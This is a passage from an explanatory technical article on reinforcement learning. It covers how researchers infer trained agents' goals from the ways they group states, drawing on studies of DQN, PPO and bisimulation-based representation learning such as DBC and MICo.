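| Bisimulation classes | Which states give equal rewards for every action | The sign, size and order of the rewards |
| Bisimulation distances | Limits on how much rewards differ between states | The sign, and a constant for each action |
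| Q* classes | Which states have equal action values | The values themselves, and which action is best |
| Q* classes and the odds of each action | The gaps between action values, and the reward up to one number per class if the transitions and discount factor are known | The potential of each class |
| Q* numbers | The best action, and what each mistake would cost | Whether a reward comes now or later, as with Hall and Nine |
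| Q* numbers, transitions and discount factor | The exact reward for every state and action | Nothing |

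## How are groupings read out of a trained agent?

To group a trained agent's states, an observer must decide which numbers to record, how close two numbers must be to count as equal, and which states to check. Each decision can change the groups and therefore the goal the observer infers.

### From the agent's outputs

The simplest method uses only the agent's Q values. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used it to find situations in which trained agents fail. One of their agents played Cart-Pole, where a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Each state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The procedure has four steps:

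1. Run the agent from many random starting points and record every state it visits.
2. For each state, record the network's Q value for each action.
3. Choose a width d, divide every Q value by d and round up.
4. Put two states in the same class if the results match for every action.

This is Abel's bucket rule, applied to a network's estimates instead of the true Q*. It takes only one pass through the network per state. The choice of states to sample matters more, because a trained agent seldom visits the states that its policy avoids. Zolfagharian and colleagues therefore combined 1,500 episodes of the trained agent with 611 from its training, mostly from the later stages, which gave them about 250,000 states.

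To choose d, they trained a classifier to predict whether the cart would run off the track in an episode. The classifier's only input was which classes the agent had visited.

| Width d | Number of classes | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% |
| 1 | 1,035 | 97% |
| 5 | 134 | 84% |
| 100 | 4 | 77% |

At the finest width, the classifier did no better than always predicting "no fault", which would be correct for the 65% of episodes in which the cart stayed on the track. Most classes at that width contain a single state, so the classifier can apply little of what it learns from one episode to another. At the coarsest widths, the classes no longer separate safe states from dangerous ones.

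Accuracy peaks at d = 1 in Cart-Pole, but other tasks may not have a single most accurate grouping. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, accuracy was 99% at every width tested from 0.5 to 1,000, although the number of classes fell from 83,887 to 38. A width that works well for predicting accidents also may not be the best one for inferring a goal.

To interpret a class, Zolfagharian and colleagues looked at the positions, speeds and angles of its states. Two of the classes that predicted a fault contained states where the cart was near the right-hand edge and the pole leaned far to the right. In those states, the agent could keep the pole from falling only by driving off the track.

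They also state that the agent takes the same action in all states of a class, but the rule doesn't guarantee this. With d = 1, a state with Q values of 9.2 for left and 9.7 for right falls into the same buckets as a state with 9.7 for left and 9.2 for right, although their best actions are opposite.

### Two tolerances, two stories

Suppose a trained network gives the outputs below for the example's eight states. The observer rounds each output to the nearest multiple of a chosen width. This works like the bucket rule, except that the edges lie halfway between multiples, so small errors around 0 don't split a class.

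| State | Output for left, right | Rounded to the nearest 1 | Rounded to the nearest 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 9.8, 0.1 | 10, 0 | 7, 0 |
| Blue | 10.1, 0.0 | 10, 0 | 7, 0 |
| Mirror | 0.2, 9.9 | 0, 10 | 0, 7 |
| Small | 4.1, 0.1 | 4, 0 | 7, 0 |
| Nine | 9.1, 0.0 | 9, 0 | 7, 0 |
| Change | 9.9, 3.1 | 10, 3 | 7, 0 |
| Hall | 8.7, 0.1 | 9, 0 | 7, 0 |
| End | 0.0, 0.0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With a width of 1, the observer gets the six Q* classes and concludes that the agent cares how much reward each side brings. With a width of 7, there are only three classes: states where left is good, states where right is good, and End. The observer might then conclude that the agent wants to pick the correct side and doesn't care whether it gets 4 or 10. The two conclusions predict different behaviour. If one door led to Red and another to Small, an agent that cares about the amount would choose Red, while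 an agent that only wants to pick the correct side would have no preference. A width of 0.1 would put all eight states in separate classes, so the agent would seem to care even about the colour of the walls.

The outputs alone don't determine the right width, but an observer can narrow it down. If retraining the same network changes its output for Red by 0.3, a gap of 0.3 between Red and Blue means little, and a width that separates them is too small. A width is too large if it merges states whose differences affect the agent's choices, as a width of 7 does with Red and Small. The separation of Red from Mirror is more trustworthy because it appears at all three widths.

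### From internal activity

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn to estimate Q from the screens of Atari games. Their basic procedure was as follows:

1. Let the trained agent play, and record 120,000 states. For each one, save the screen, the Q values and the activity of the last hidden layer, which is a list of 512 numbers.
2. Reduce the 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the activity varies most.
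3. Use t-SNE, a method for drawing maps of complicated data, to place the states in two dimensions so that states with similar activity lie close together.
4. Colour the map by features of the game, such as the position of the ball, and look for what the states in each cluster have in common.

The last step requires custom code for each game, and the observer can find only patterns in features that somebody thought to measure.

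Zahavy and colleagues also automated the clustering with K-means, which places K centres and assigns each state to the nearest one. Standard clustering treats the states as independent samples, but successive moments of a game are nearly identical. They therefore included up to seven states before and after each state when comparing it with the centres. They tried between 15 and 25 clusters because they found models with more clusters too cumbersome to analyse and models with fewer too simple. The number of clusters therefore depends more on what a person can read than on how many distinctions the network makes.

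They chose among the groupings by checking how compact the clusters were, how rarely the agent moved between them, how predictable those moves were, and how well a simplified model built from the clusters reproduced the network's value estimates. None of 10,000 random groupings scored better than the one they chose. This is a weak test, since clusters of the raw screens would probably beat random groupings too.

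Their clustering is a flawed test of whether agents group states by value. It used the two map coordinates and the network's own value estimate, so clusters will tend to differ in value even if the hidden layer doesn't organise states that way.

The clusters contained information about how well the agent was playing. Zahavy and colleagues used them to flag games that were starting to resemble the agent's worst ones. In the unflagged games, the agent's average score was 36% above its overall average in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman.

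The agent's goals are harder to infer from the clusters. In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. States in which the submarine carried a diver formed their own clusters, but the agent's value estimates and behavior suggest that rescuing divers wasn't its goal. Its value estimates didn't rise when it picked up a diver. It never collected more than two, although the game awards points for them only in groups of six, and it sometimes shot at them as if they were enemies. The agent had a different reason to keep track of divers, since it loses a life if it surfaces without one.

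### Comparing pairs of states

Representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists developed to compare patterns of brain activity, doesn't require the observer to choose a number of clusters. The observer starts with a candidate grouping and checks whether the network represents members of the same class alike. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* applies it to agents in a maze:

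1. Show the network every state, and record the activity of each layer.
2. For each unit in a layer, subtract its average activity over all states.
3. For every pair of states, compute the cosine similarity of their activity lists x and y, which is x · y / (|x| |y|). It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
4. Arrange the results in a table with a row and a column for each state.
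5. Average the entries for pairs in the same class, and compare the result with the average for all pairs.

Subtracting the average activity can greatly change the result. Suppose a layer has two units, and their activity is (10, 2) in one state and (10, 0) in another. The cosine similarity is 0.98, mostly because the first unit is strongly active in both states. If these are the only two states, subtracting the average of (10, 1) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

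The comparison with all pairs matters because training can make a network's activity more similar across all states. A similarity of 0.6 within classes means little if randomly chosen pairs of states also have a similarity of 0.6. The maze study also measured each network before training, because even random connections tend to produce similar activity for similar images.

Candidate groupings can also overlap. In the maze, 62% of the pairs of states that a homomorphism treats as equivalent also share a best action, so a network that grouped states by homomorphism would show some similarity between states with the same best action. But only 5% of pairs with the same best action are equivalent under the homomorphism. This low overlap made it possible to tell that DQN and PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, had learned different groupings.

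Those two algorithms also differ in the data they learn from. DQN uses a store of old experiences, while PPO uses only recent play. The researchers therefore added Deep SARSA, which estimates values like DQN but learns from its current play like PPO.

The main difficulty is the number of pairs. A sample of 120,000 states, the size Zahavy and colleagues used, has about 7.2 billion pairs, so large tasks require a smaller sample. The method can also test only groupings the observer has thought of. For Pong, for example, nobody has worked out the exact homomorphism, so the researchers compared each screen with its upside-down mirror image, which covers only some of the states that ought to match.

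### From behaviour

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) groups states in which the agent acts similarly. Each group is a node in an abstract policy graph, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. The inputs are the policy, a record of transitions and a list of yes-or-no features for each state. The method also uses the agent's value estimates, so it isn't purely behavioural.

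1. Discard recorded transitions in which the agent did something its current policy would not do.
2. Sort the remaining states into classes by the agent's action.
3. Within each class, calculate the importance of each feature. This is the difference between the average value of states with the feature and states without it, multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of states that have it.
4. Find the most important feature in any class, and split that class in two by it.
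5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no feature's importance exceeds a tolerance ε.
6. Draw an arrow from one class to another if any transitions connect them, and label it with their share of all transitions from the first class.

In the eight-state example, an optimal agent goes left in Red, Blue, Small, Nine, Change and Hall. Suppose the only features are whether the walls are blue and whether the room is small. Small is worth 4 and the others 9.6 on average, so being small has an importance of 5.6 × √(1/6 × 5/6) ≈ 2.1. Colour has no effect on value, but blue walls still have an importance of about 0.6 because the states without them include Small, which lowers their average. With ε = 1, the procedure splits off Small and stops, because the importance of blue walls then falls to 0.2, below ε. With ε = 0.1, it would split off Blue as well. Topin and Veloso suggest setting ε to the smallest gap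 in value between the best and second-best actions.

The arrows can also mislead. With ε = 1, Red, Blue, Nine, Change and Hall are in one class. If each appears once in the record, four of their five transitions lead to End and one stays within the class, from Hall to Red. According to the graph, an agent in the class has a 20% chance of still being there after one step and a 4% chance after two. In fact, an agent in Hall always stays in the class for one more step, an agent in any of the other four rooms leaves at once, and none stays for two.

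The procedure examines one feature at a time, so it can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a key opens a door only if the two are the same colour. If every combination of colours is equally common, neither colour affects the average value on its own. As long as the agent tries the door every time, the procedure will leave matching and mismatched pairs in one class.

Topin and Veloso tested the method in a simulated workshop where the agent makes parts to build a final product. With 15 items, the workshop has 32,768 states. Given a tenth of the states, the method was right more than 93% of the time about whether a feature mattered, and given 80% of them, it was right 98.7% of the time. Its running time grows with the square of the number of features and in proportion to the number of transitions. However, Topin and Veloso computed the policies and values by value iteration,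 so the test doesn't show how well the method works with the errors of a trained network.

### Does the grouping belong to the agent?

Some apparent groupings come from the images rather than the agent. An observer can check for this by running the same analysis on the raw observations and on the untrained network. In Seaquest, a few pixels show whether the submarine is carrying a diver. If the analysis groups states with and without a diver together on the raw screens but separates them on the trained network, training probably produced the distinction.

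Repeating the training, and not only the analysis, shows which classes are specific to one training run. Zolfagharian and colleagues ran their search 20 times but describe only one trained agent for each task, so their repetitions measure how much the search varies rather than how much the classes would vary between agents. A class that appears in only one training run may still be a real feature of that agent, but it is weak evidence about the reward function that all the agents share.

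None of these checks shows whether the agent uses a distinction. To find out, an observer has to intervene, for example by running the network on Blue, replacing the activity in one layer with the activity from Red, and seeing whether the agent's choice changes. If each layer receives input only from the one before, swapping a whole layer is pointless because the network will produce its usual output for Red. Swapping only the units that respond to wall colour is more useful. If the agent has a memory, the observer can also swap its contents and watch what the agent does over the following steps.

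Another option is to replace the network's activity in each state with the average for that state's class and let the agent keep playing. If its choices stay the same, it doesn't need the differences between states in the same class. If they change, the classes may be too coarse, or the averages may be unlike anything the network has encountered.

Zolfagharian and colleagues did something similar with whole states. They joined the beginning of one recorded episode to the end of another at two states of the same class and replayed the result. If the agent departed from the recording, they showed it the recorded state instead of the real one. If it still chose a different action, they discarded the episode. Discarding made sense for finding faults, but a test of the classes should count the discarded episodes, because they may show that states in the same class were not interchangeable.

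### Tests on people

Researchers often judge these methods by whether the result looks sensible. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a plausible explanation can increase people's trust in an agent without reflecting how it makes decisions. Saulières (2026), in a later review with the same main title, counted 238 papers in the field. Only 55 included a user study, and the same number compared their method with another way of explaining agents.

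*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a test in which researchers change the reward function, so that they know what each agent learned to pursue, and then ask people to identify the goal from an explanation. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) reports such a test, in which 100 participants tried to identify the goals of agents playing Pacman. How easy people found the task did not correlate with their accuracy, and their confidence was only very weakly related to it. An observer who finds a cluster map convincing should therefore check the method on agents trained with known rewards.

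Even this test doesn't cover sub-goals, the smaller aims that make up a larger one. In Breakout, for example, Zahavy and colleagues found clusters in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the bricks, which looks like a step towards a high score. But the researchers who proposed the test know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goals.

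## Do trained agents group states by value?

Networks that learn to predict values tend to represent states similarly when the states are interchangeable and therefore have the same value, while networks that learn to choose actions tend to do so when the states share the same best action. The clearest evidence comes from *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026), in which Halvagal, Lee and Chung trained both kinds of network on the same maze with the same reward.

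### Learning values and learning actions

A DQN outputs a Q value for each action. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves the output for the action just taken towards

r + γ × (the largest Q value the network gives in s′)

In the eight-state example, a well-trained DQN would output about 10 for going left in Red and about 4 for going left in Small. Left is the best action in both rooms, but the network still has to distinguish the rooms to output the correct values.

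PPO trains an actor, which outputs a probability for each action, and a critic, which estimates the value of the state. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turned out than the critic expected. The algorithm adjusts the actor to increase the average of

the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ)A

Here ρ (rho) is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip(ρ) is ρ limited to a narrow range around 1. Training makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, but clipping removes the benefit of a large change in a single round.

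Suppose the actor starts by going left half the time. In Red, the critic predicts 5 and going left yields 10, so the advantage is 5. In Small, the critic predicts 2 and going left yields 4, so the advantage is 2. Both advantages make the actor more likely to go left. Once it always goes left, the critic predicts 10 in Red and 4 in Small, the advantages fall to 0, and the actor no longer needs to distinguish the two rooms. The critic still has to distinguish them to predict their values, and in many PPO agents the actor and critic share most of their layers.

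### A maze with six forks

Halvagal and colleagues used a maze that neuroscientists designed for mice, in which the path forks six times. Each agent could move up, down, left or right, and got a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Both agents' networks had the same two image-processing layers followed by two layers of 128 units, and both agents learned to solve the maze optimally.

Many places in such a maze are equivalent under an MDP homomorphism, the kind of grouping that allows actions to be relabelled. If the goal is at one of the ends in the left half, the 32 dead ends in the right half are all equally far from it, and an agent in any of them faces the same task once the directions are relabelled. The best first step can still differ, because the way out is up from one dead end and left from another.

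In DQN, the two 128-unit layers represented equivalent states as more alike than the average pair, especially deep in the maze. States with the same best action were hardly more alike than average. PPO showed the opposite pattern at every depth. It grouped states by best action even in the critic's own part of the network, which estimates values. An observer therefore can't assume that the part of an agent that estimates values also groups states by value.

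About 2.4% of all pairs of states are equivalent under the homomorphism, and 30% share a best action. Only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are also equivalent, so if DQN grouped states purely by equivalence, pairs that share a best action would hardly stand out, which fits the result.

The best action explains PPO's results less well. Equivalent pairs share a best action 62% of the time, about twice the average rate. If PPO's similarities depended only on the best action, these pairs should show a little under half of the increase in similarity that same-action pairs show, but they stayed close to average. PPO's layers may therefore also reflect something else, such as position. Neighbouring squares in a corridor usually share a best action and look much alike, while equivalent squares are often in different arms of the maze.

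DQN's grouping can't be complete either. In 38% of equivalent pairs, the best action differs between the two states. If the last layer before the output gave both states identical activity, the network would output the same Q values for both and choose the wrong action in one of them. So the layer must represent what the two states have in common while still distinguishing between directions.

### Separating the objective from the data

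DQN and PPO differ in the data they learn from as well as in their learning objective, so Halvagal and colleagues compared both with Deep SARSA, which learns values from its current play. They trained Deep SARSA on a smaller maze with four forks and random starting points, and retrained DQN and PPO on it. Deep SARSA and DQN represented equivalent states alike, but PPO did not. This suggests that the learning objective is the main cause of the difference.

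The control is imperfect. Deep SARSA learned too slowly from a single distant reward, so the researchers added potential-based shaping based on the distance to the goal. Equivalent states are equally far from the goal, so the shaping keeps them equivalent. But it also gives the network extra training on distance, which equivalent states have in common. In the smaller maze, DQN and Deep SARSA also showed a moderate increase in similarity for states with the same best action, so they differed from PPO only in degree.

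In both DQN and PPO, similarity first rose across many kinds of state pairs, but the increase lasted mainly for the kind that each network characteristically groups together. This pattern was in place before the agent's performance peaked, so an observer might be able to identify a grouping in an agent that hasn't finished learning.

### Weaker results in other tasks

In Cart-Pole, the researchers compared 500 random states with their mirror images, in which the cart and pole have the opposite positions and speeds. Only DQN represented mirror images as more alike than random pairs, which is somewhat surprising because mirror images normally call for opposite pushes. But DQN, like PPO, also grouped states by action. Both networks had similar activity in states where they chose the same action, and opposite activity in states where they chose different ones.

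In Pong, DQN represented a screen and its upside-down version as only slightly more alike than a random pair of screens. PPO grouped states by chosen action, but only near the end of the network and most strongly in the actor's output. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that image-processing layers, which operate on small patches of the screen, may have trouble representing a symmetry of the whole screen.

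They also tested whether the difference has practical effects. A network that has learned that mirror images are equivalent might do better in another game with the same symmetry. They trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and trained them on a second game. The scores below are averages over the final 200 episodes, without and with the earlier training.

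| First game | Second game | DQN without → with | PPO without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Breakout | 4.2 → 4.9 | 5.1 → 4.7 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 4.2 → 5.5 | 5.1 → 5.1 |
| Breakout | Pong | 11.8 → 12.7 | 2.1 → −1.7 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 11.8 → 5.9 | 2.1 → −2.1 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 19.3 → 19.3 | 15.7 → 15.2 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 19.3 → 20.2 | 15.7 → 16.8 |

Earlier training on another game helped DQN more often than PPO, but the evidence for the symmetry explanation is weak. Breakout and Space Invaders share a left-right symmetry, while Pong has a top-bottom symmetry. As expected, DQN gained most when it moved from Space Invaders to Breakout and lost heavily when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong. But moving from Breakout to Space Invaders brought no gain, and both moves away from Pong helped a little despite the change of symmetry. There were only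 three runs of each kind, and all but one of DQN's gains are smaller than the spread of its scores without the earlier training. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link only as a correlation, and propose testing whether PPO transfers better when it is trained to represent mirror images alike.

### The same kind of maze in a language model

A language model can find its way through a maze described in its prompt without any training on that maze. Halvagal and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024. They gave it a maze of 15 numbered points, shuffled the numbers so that they gave no clues, and asked it to reach a fixed goal. They recorded the activity of every layer just after the model had read its starting point.

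The researchers described the maze in six formats, including a tree drawn with text characters, an ordered list of connections, and the same list shuffled. In every format, the model represented starting points alike if they had the same best first move, beginning in the early layers. It represented equivalent points alike only when given the drawing or, more weakly, the ordered list. They checked that this wasn't just because the model grouped points at the same depth in the tree.

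So one model with one goal can group the same situations differently depending on how they are described. The study doesn't settle whether training a language model by reinforcement learning would change its groupings. The researchers suspect that methods like PPO might push the model further towards grouping by action.

### What the similarity scores leave open

The maze can't show whether DQN groups states by value or by the stricter test of a homomorphism. The only reward is at the goal, so a state's value depends only on its distance from the goal. Equivalent states always have the same value, so a network that recorded only value would also represent equivalent states alike. Separating the two explanations would require pairs like Hall and Nine, which have the same value but give their rewards at different times. A maze with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away would contain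 some of these pairs.

Cosine similarity, the study's only measure, also favours whatever takes up most of a network's activity. In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a small network learned to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both correctly on new examples, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in its last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%. When the researchers compared this network with others, it looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. This is partly because networks usually learn easy features first. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap between the two features narrowed.

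PPO's layers could therefore contain accurate information about value that barely affects the similarity scores. This is likely in the maze, because the critic computes its value estimates from the same layers. The scores show which distinctions dominate a network's activity, but an agent may well rely on less prominent ones. Halvagal and colleagues also didn't alter the activity to see whether behaviour changed, so their results don't show that either agent uses its grouping to choose actions.

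### Actors and critics in separate networks

A different approach is to look inside one agent whose actor and critic don't share layers. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) explained in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* why the actor and critic might need different information. Two levels of the game Ninja open with essentially the same scene except for the background, and moving right is best in both. But a typical agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With a reward of 10 at the end and a discount factor of 0.99, the openings are worth about 7.9 and 6.1. A critic can learn to tell them apart by background colour, which doesn't help the actor choose a move.

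Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the smallest set of classes that the actor and the critic each need. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor needs two classes, "accept" and "reject". The critic needs one class for each possible value, and the value depends on how many parts are left. An agent that saw only the critic's classes couldn't tell good parts from bad ones. Its best policy would be to reject everything, because accepting a defective part ends the task.

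They then trained agents on 16 games and measured how much information each part contained. The figures below are for PPO, compared with an agent whose actor and critic share layers.

| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
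| Whether one state directly follows another | −96% | +324% |

Most of this fits the maze study, since the actor specialises in actions and the critic in values and what happens next. But the actor also gained information about value, which Garcin and colleagues traced to the data the agent collected. The critic's estimates influence how the actor learns and therefore where the agent goes. With a separate critic, the agent visited situations that revealed more about their value, and the actor extracted about the same share of this information as before. Finding value information in an actor therefore doesn't show that the actor has learned to look for it.

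These results also help explain PPO's behaviour in the maze, where the actor and critic shared layers and the actor's training seems to have shaped those layers more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, notes that when the critic's errors dominate training instead, the shared layers may become good for predicting values but poor for improving the policy. Developers set how much weight each part gets, so two PPO agents with the same reward might also group states differently. The later discussion of the game CoinRun covers the separate question of whether an actor and critic can learn different goals.

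### How far grouping by action can go

In the extreme case, an action-trained network's last hidden layer encodes only the best action. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitate Optimal Policy*, observed this in a small grid world and named it action collapse. States with the same best action converged on a single pattern of activity. The patterns for different actions moved as far apart as possible, with a cosine similarity of −1/(K − 1) for K actions, or −1/3 for four. The layer then has no information about whether a state is worth 10 or 4.

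However, the grid was artificial, in that the agent saw every state, each action was best in the same number of states, and each state came up equally often. Zhou and colleagues also found action collapse in a car-racing game but not in Breakout or Pong. The Pong result fits the weaker grouping by action that Halvagal and colleagues found in that game.

Networks can form such groupings without being given a reward function. Qi, Yin and Yang (2024), in *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, trained networks to copy an expert's actions. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has four possible actions, the networks' activity clustered by action. In a task of pushing a block to a target, where actions varied continuously, the activity clustered by where the target lay relative to the block and which way the block had to turn. Grouping similar actions together revealed no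 such clusters. An observer could learn a good deal about the block-pushing task from the clusters based on position and turning direction.

Developers can also add distinctions between states by giving an agent extra training tasks. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), PPO agents searched for food in a simulated world while also learning to predict their own position. Without the prediction task, attempts to read an agent's position from its network did no better than chance, and the agent performed worse. An observer who didn't know about the prediction task might attribute the network's position information to the reward function.

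### Same reward, different groupings

Researchers have compared the representations that different algorithms learn since at least 2018, when *An Atari Model Zoo* released agents trained by several algorithms on the same games. *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021) compared networks with identical layers but different training objectives, using images from a simulated rodent's point of view. The network trained by reinforcement learning differed most from the others. Repeated runs with the same objective gave similar results, which suggests that the objective mattered more than chance, although there was only one reinforcement learning network.

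An earlier paper, *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022), seems to conflict with the maze study, where the network treats 32 dead ends as alike. The paper measured how much a training step on one state changes a network's predictions for others. DQNs in Atari games with frequent rewards updated each state almost separately, like a lookup table, while actors spread each update over many states, at least early in training. But DQNs that received no reward continued to spread their updates, and the maze, with a single reward at the goal, may be closer to that case. Also, how learning spreads between states, which the paper measured, can differ from how similarly the network represents them.

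Two agents can have the same reward and do equally well but group states differently, so a grouping alone can mislead someone trying to infer a goal. In the eight-state example, a grouping like DQN's would put Red with Mirror and keep Small apart, while one like PPO's would put Red with Small and keep Mirror apart. An observer who saw only PPO's grouping might conclude that the agent just wants to go left, or that it doesn't care how much reward it gets. Both conclusions could be wrong, because the training algorithm alone could have produced the grouping.

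An observer can still use Bayes' rule by asking how likely the grouping is given both the goal and the learning algorithm. This requires knowing what groupings each algorithm produces for different goals. The maze study changed the algorithm but kept the reward fixed, so it can't show how much a grouping depends on the goal. To measure this, one could train several DQN and several PPO agents on each of two goals in the same maze. Moving the goal changes which squares are equivalent and which actions are best, so comparing the agents would show how much each algorithm's groupings depend on the goal.

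## What do agents discard when they are trained to keep only what matters for value?

The networks in the maze study grouped states as a side effect of learning to predict values or choose actions. Researchers can also train an agent specifically to group states, usually so that it ignores distractions such as clouds or passing scenery. Ideally, the agent then discards every detail that doesn't affect its present or future rewards. In practice, it may keep some irrelevant details, and it can lose details it needs when rewards are rare.

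### Copying the bisimulation metric

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). The encoder, the part of the network that reads the camera image, turns each state into a list of numbers, z. DBC trains the encoder so that the distance between two lists matches the on-policy bisimulation distance between the two states. One round of training works like this:

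1. The agent acts, and stores the image, the action, the reward and the next image in its memory.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored steps and pairs each one with another at random.
3. The encoder produces z for both states in a pair. Their current distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists.
4. A second network, the dynamics model, predicts the next z for each state. Each prediction is a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean μ and a spread Σ.
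5. The target distance is the difference between the two rewards, plus γ times the distance between the two predictions.
6. The algorithm adjusts the encoder to bring the current distance closer to the target.

The loss, which is the quantity that step 6 reduces, is

J = ( |z₁ − z₂| − |r₁ − r₂| − γW₂ )²

W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance. For two bell curves it has a simple formula, so the algorithm doesn't have to solve a transport problem:

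W₂² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + |Σ₁^½ − Σ₂^½|²

Suppose the agent has gone left in both Red and Small, and the encoder gives (2, 1) for Red and (1, 3) for Small. These lists are 1 + 2 = 3 apart. The rewards were 10 and 4, and both rooms lead to End, so the target distance is 10 − 4 = 6. The loss is (3 − 6)² = 9, and training moves the two lists apart. If the encoder gives (2, 5) for Blue, then Red and Blue are 4 apart, but their target is 0. Training pulls them together, and the encoder gradually stops recording the colour of the walls.

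The target for Hall and Nine is 9 plus 0.9 times the predicted distance between Red and End. It reaches the correct value of 18 only once the encoder has placed Red and End 10 apart. Differences in reward therefore spread backwards through the task one step at a time, as in value iteration.

DBC only approximates the metric, because it uses a learned dynamics model instead of the true one and measures the distance between lists differently in steps 3 and 5. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, point out that the usual proof of a unique solution doesn't cover these changes. The critic's errors also train DBC's encoder, so not everything the encoder keeps comes from the bisimulation loss.

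### How MICo avoids the Wasserstein distance

DBC's shortcut works only if bell curves describe the next states well. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, dropped that assumption by changing the distance. In place of the cheapest way of matching two sets of next states, MICo uses the average distance between next states drawn independently:

U(x, y) = |r_x − r_y| + γ × the average of U(x′, y′)

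Finding the matching with the smallest average distance requires knowing all the possible next states and their probabilities, and estimates from a few samples are biased. An average over pairs of next states can instead be learned from single steps. One observed step from x and one from y are enough to move the estimate of U(x, y) towards |r_x − r_y| + γU(x′, y′), and over many such steps the estimate converges to the correct number, provided that rewards depend only on the state. This is ordinary value learning in a process whose states are pairs of the original states and whose rewards are the absolute differences between their rewards.

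The drawback is that a state can have a nonzero distance from itself. In Castro and colleagues' example, state x gives a reward of 1 and then either repeats or moves to a dead end y, with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, x is worth about 1.82 and y is worth 0. Two independent copies of x are often in different states after one step, so the distance from x to itself is about 1.06. The distance from x to y is 1.82, the difference in their values.

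An encoder gives each state a single vector, and the usual distance from a vector to itself is zero, so self-distances must be stored another way. MICo stores each state's self-distance in the length of its vector. It uses the angle between two vectors to store the corrected distance, which is U minus half of each state's self-distance. For x and y, the corrected distance is 1.82 − 0.53 = 1.29, which is less than the gap in value. The guarantee that close states have similar values therefore holds for U but not for the angles. In small random worlds, the corrected distance still exceeded the gap in value on average.

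Castro and colleagues added the MICo loss to five agents that already played Atari games well, and it raised each agent's overall score across 60 games.

### Results with distracting backgrounds

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots that an agent controls from images. Against plain backgrounds, a method that learns to reconstruct the whole image generally did best. When coloured circles moved behind the robot, DBC's scores held steady while those of other methods fell. With natural videos in the background, DBC did substantially better than the other methods.

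DBC also learned to drive in a simulator that rewarded progress along a highway and penalised collisions and steering. Its car travelled 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from the images and 107 for DeepMDP, an earlier method related to bisimulation, although DeepMDP's collisions were milder. DBC's encoder placed scenes with an obstacle on the right close together, whether the obstacle was a wall, a car or a truck. Someone who saw only that cluster could guess that the agent had to avoid obstacles.

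The information an encoder discards also limits what the agent can learn next. An encoder trained with DBC on walking worked for standing and running without further training. The researchers expect that it wouldn't work for picking up objects, because objects don't affect the reward for walking and the encoder would ignore them.

In *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) went further and imposed explicit classes. Their method uses an approximate bisimulation distance to assign each image to one of several learned prototypes, and trains the encoder to predict the assignment. It improved two standard agents when several distractions occurred at once. Its clusters also matched the robot's physical position much better than those of Proto-RL, a clustering method that doesn't use rewards. But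 the method forces the images to spread evenly over the prototypes, so the algorithm determines the sizes of the classes, rather than the task.

Newer methods often filter out distractions in other ways. In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to split each image into a relevant part and an irrelevant part. Their method got the best result in nine of 15 tests with altered colours or backgrounds. None of the nine methods they compared it with uses a bisimulation loss, so their results don't show how DBC would compare with newer methods.

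DBC's loss seems to have hurt its performance when there were no distractions. When Castro and colleagues replaced it with MICo's loss on 12 robot tasks with plain backgrounds, the score rose to that of the agent DBC was built on.

### A repaired definition

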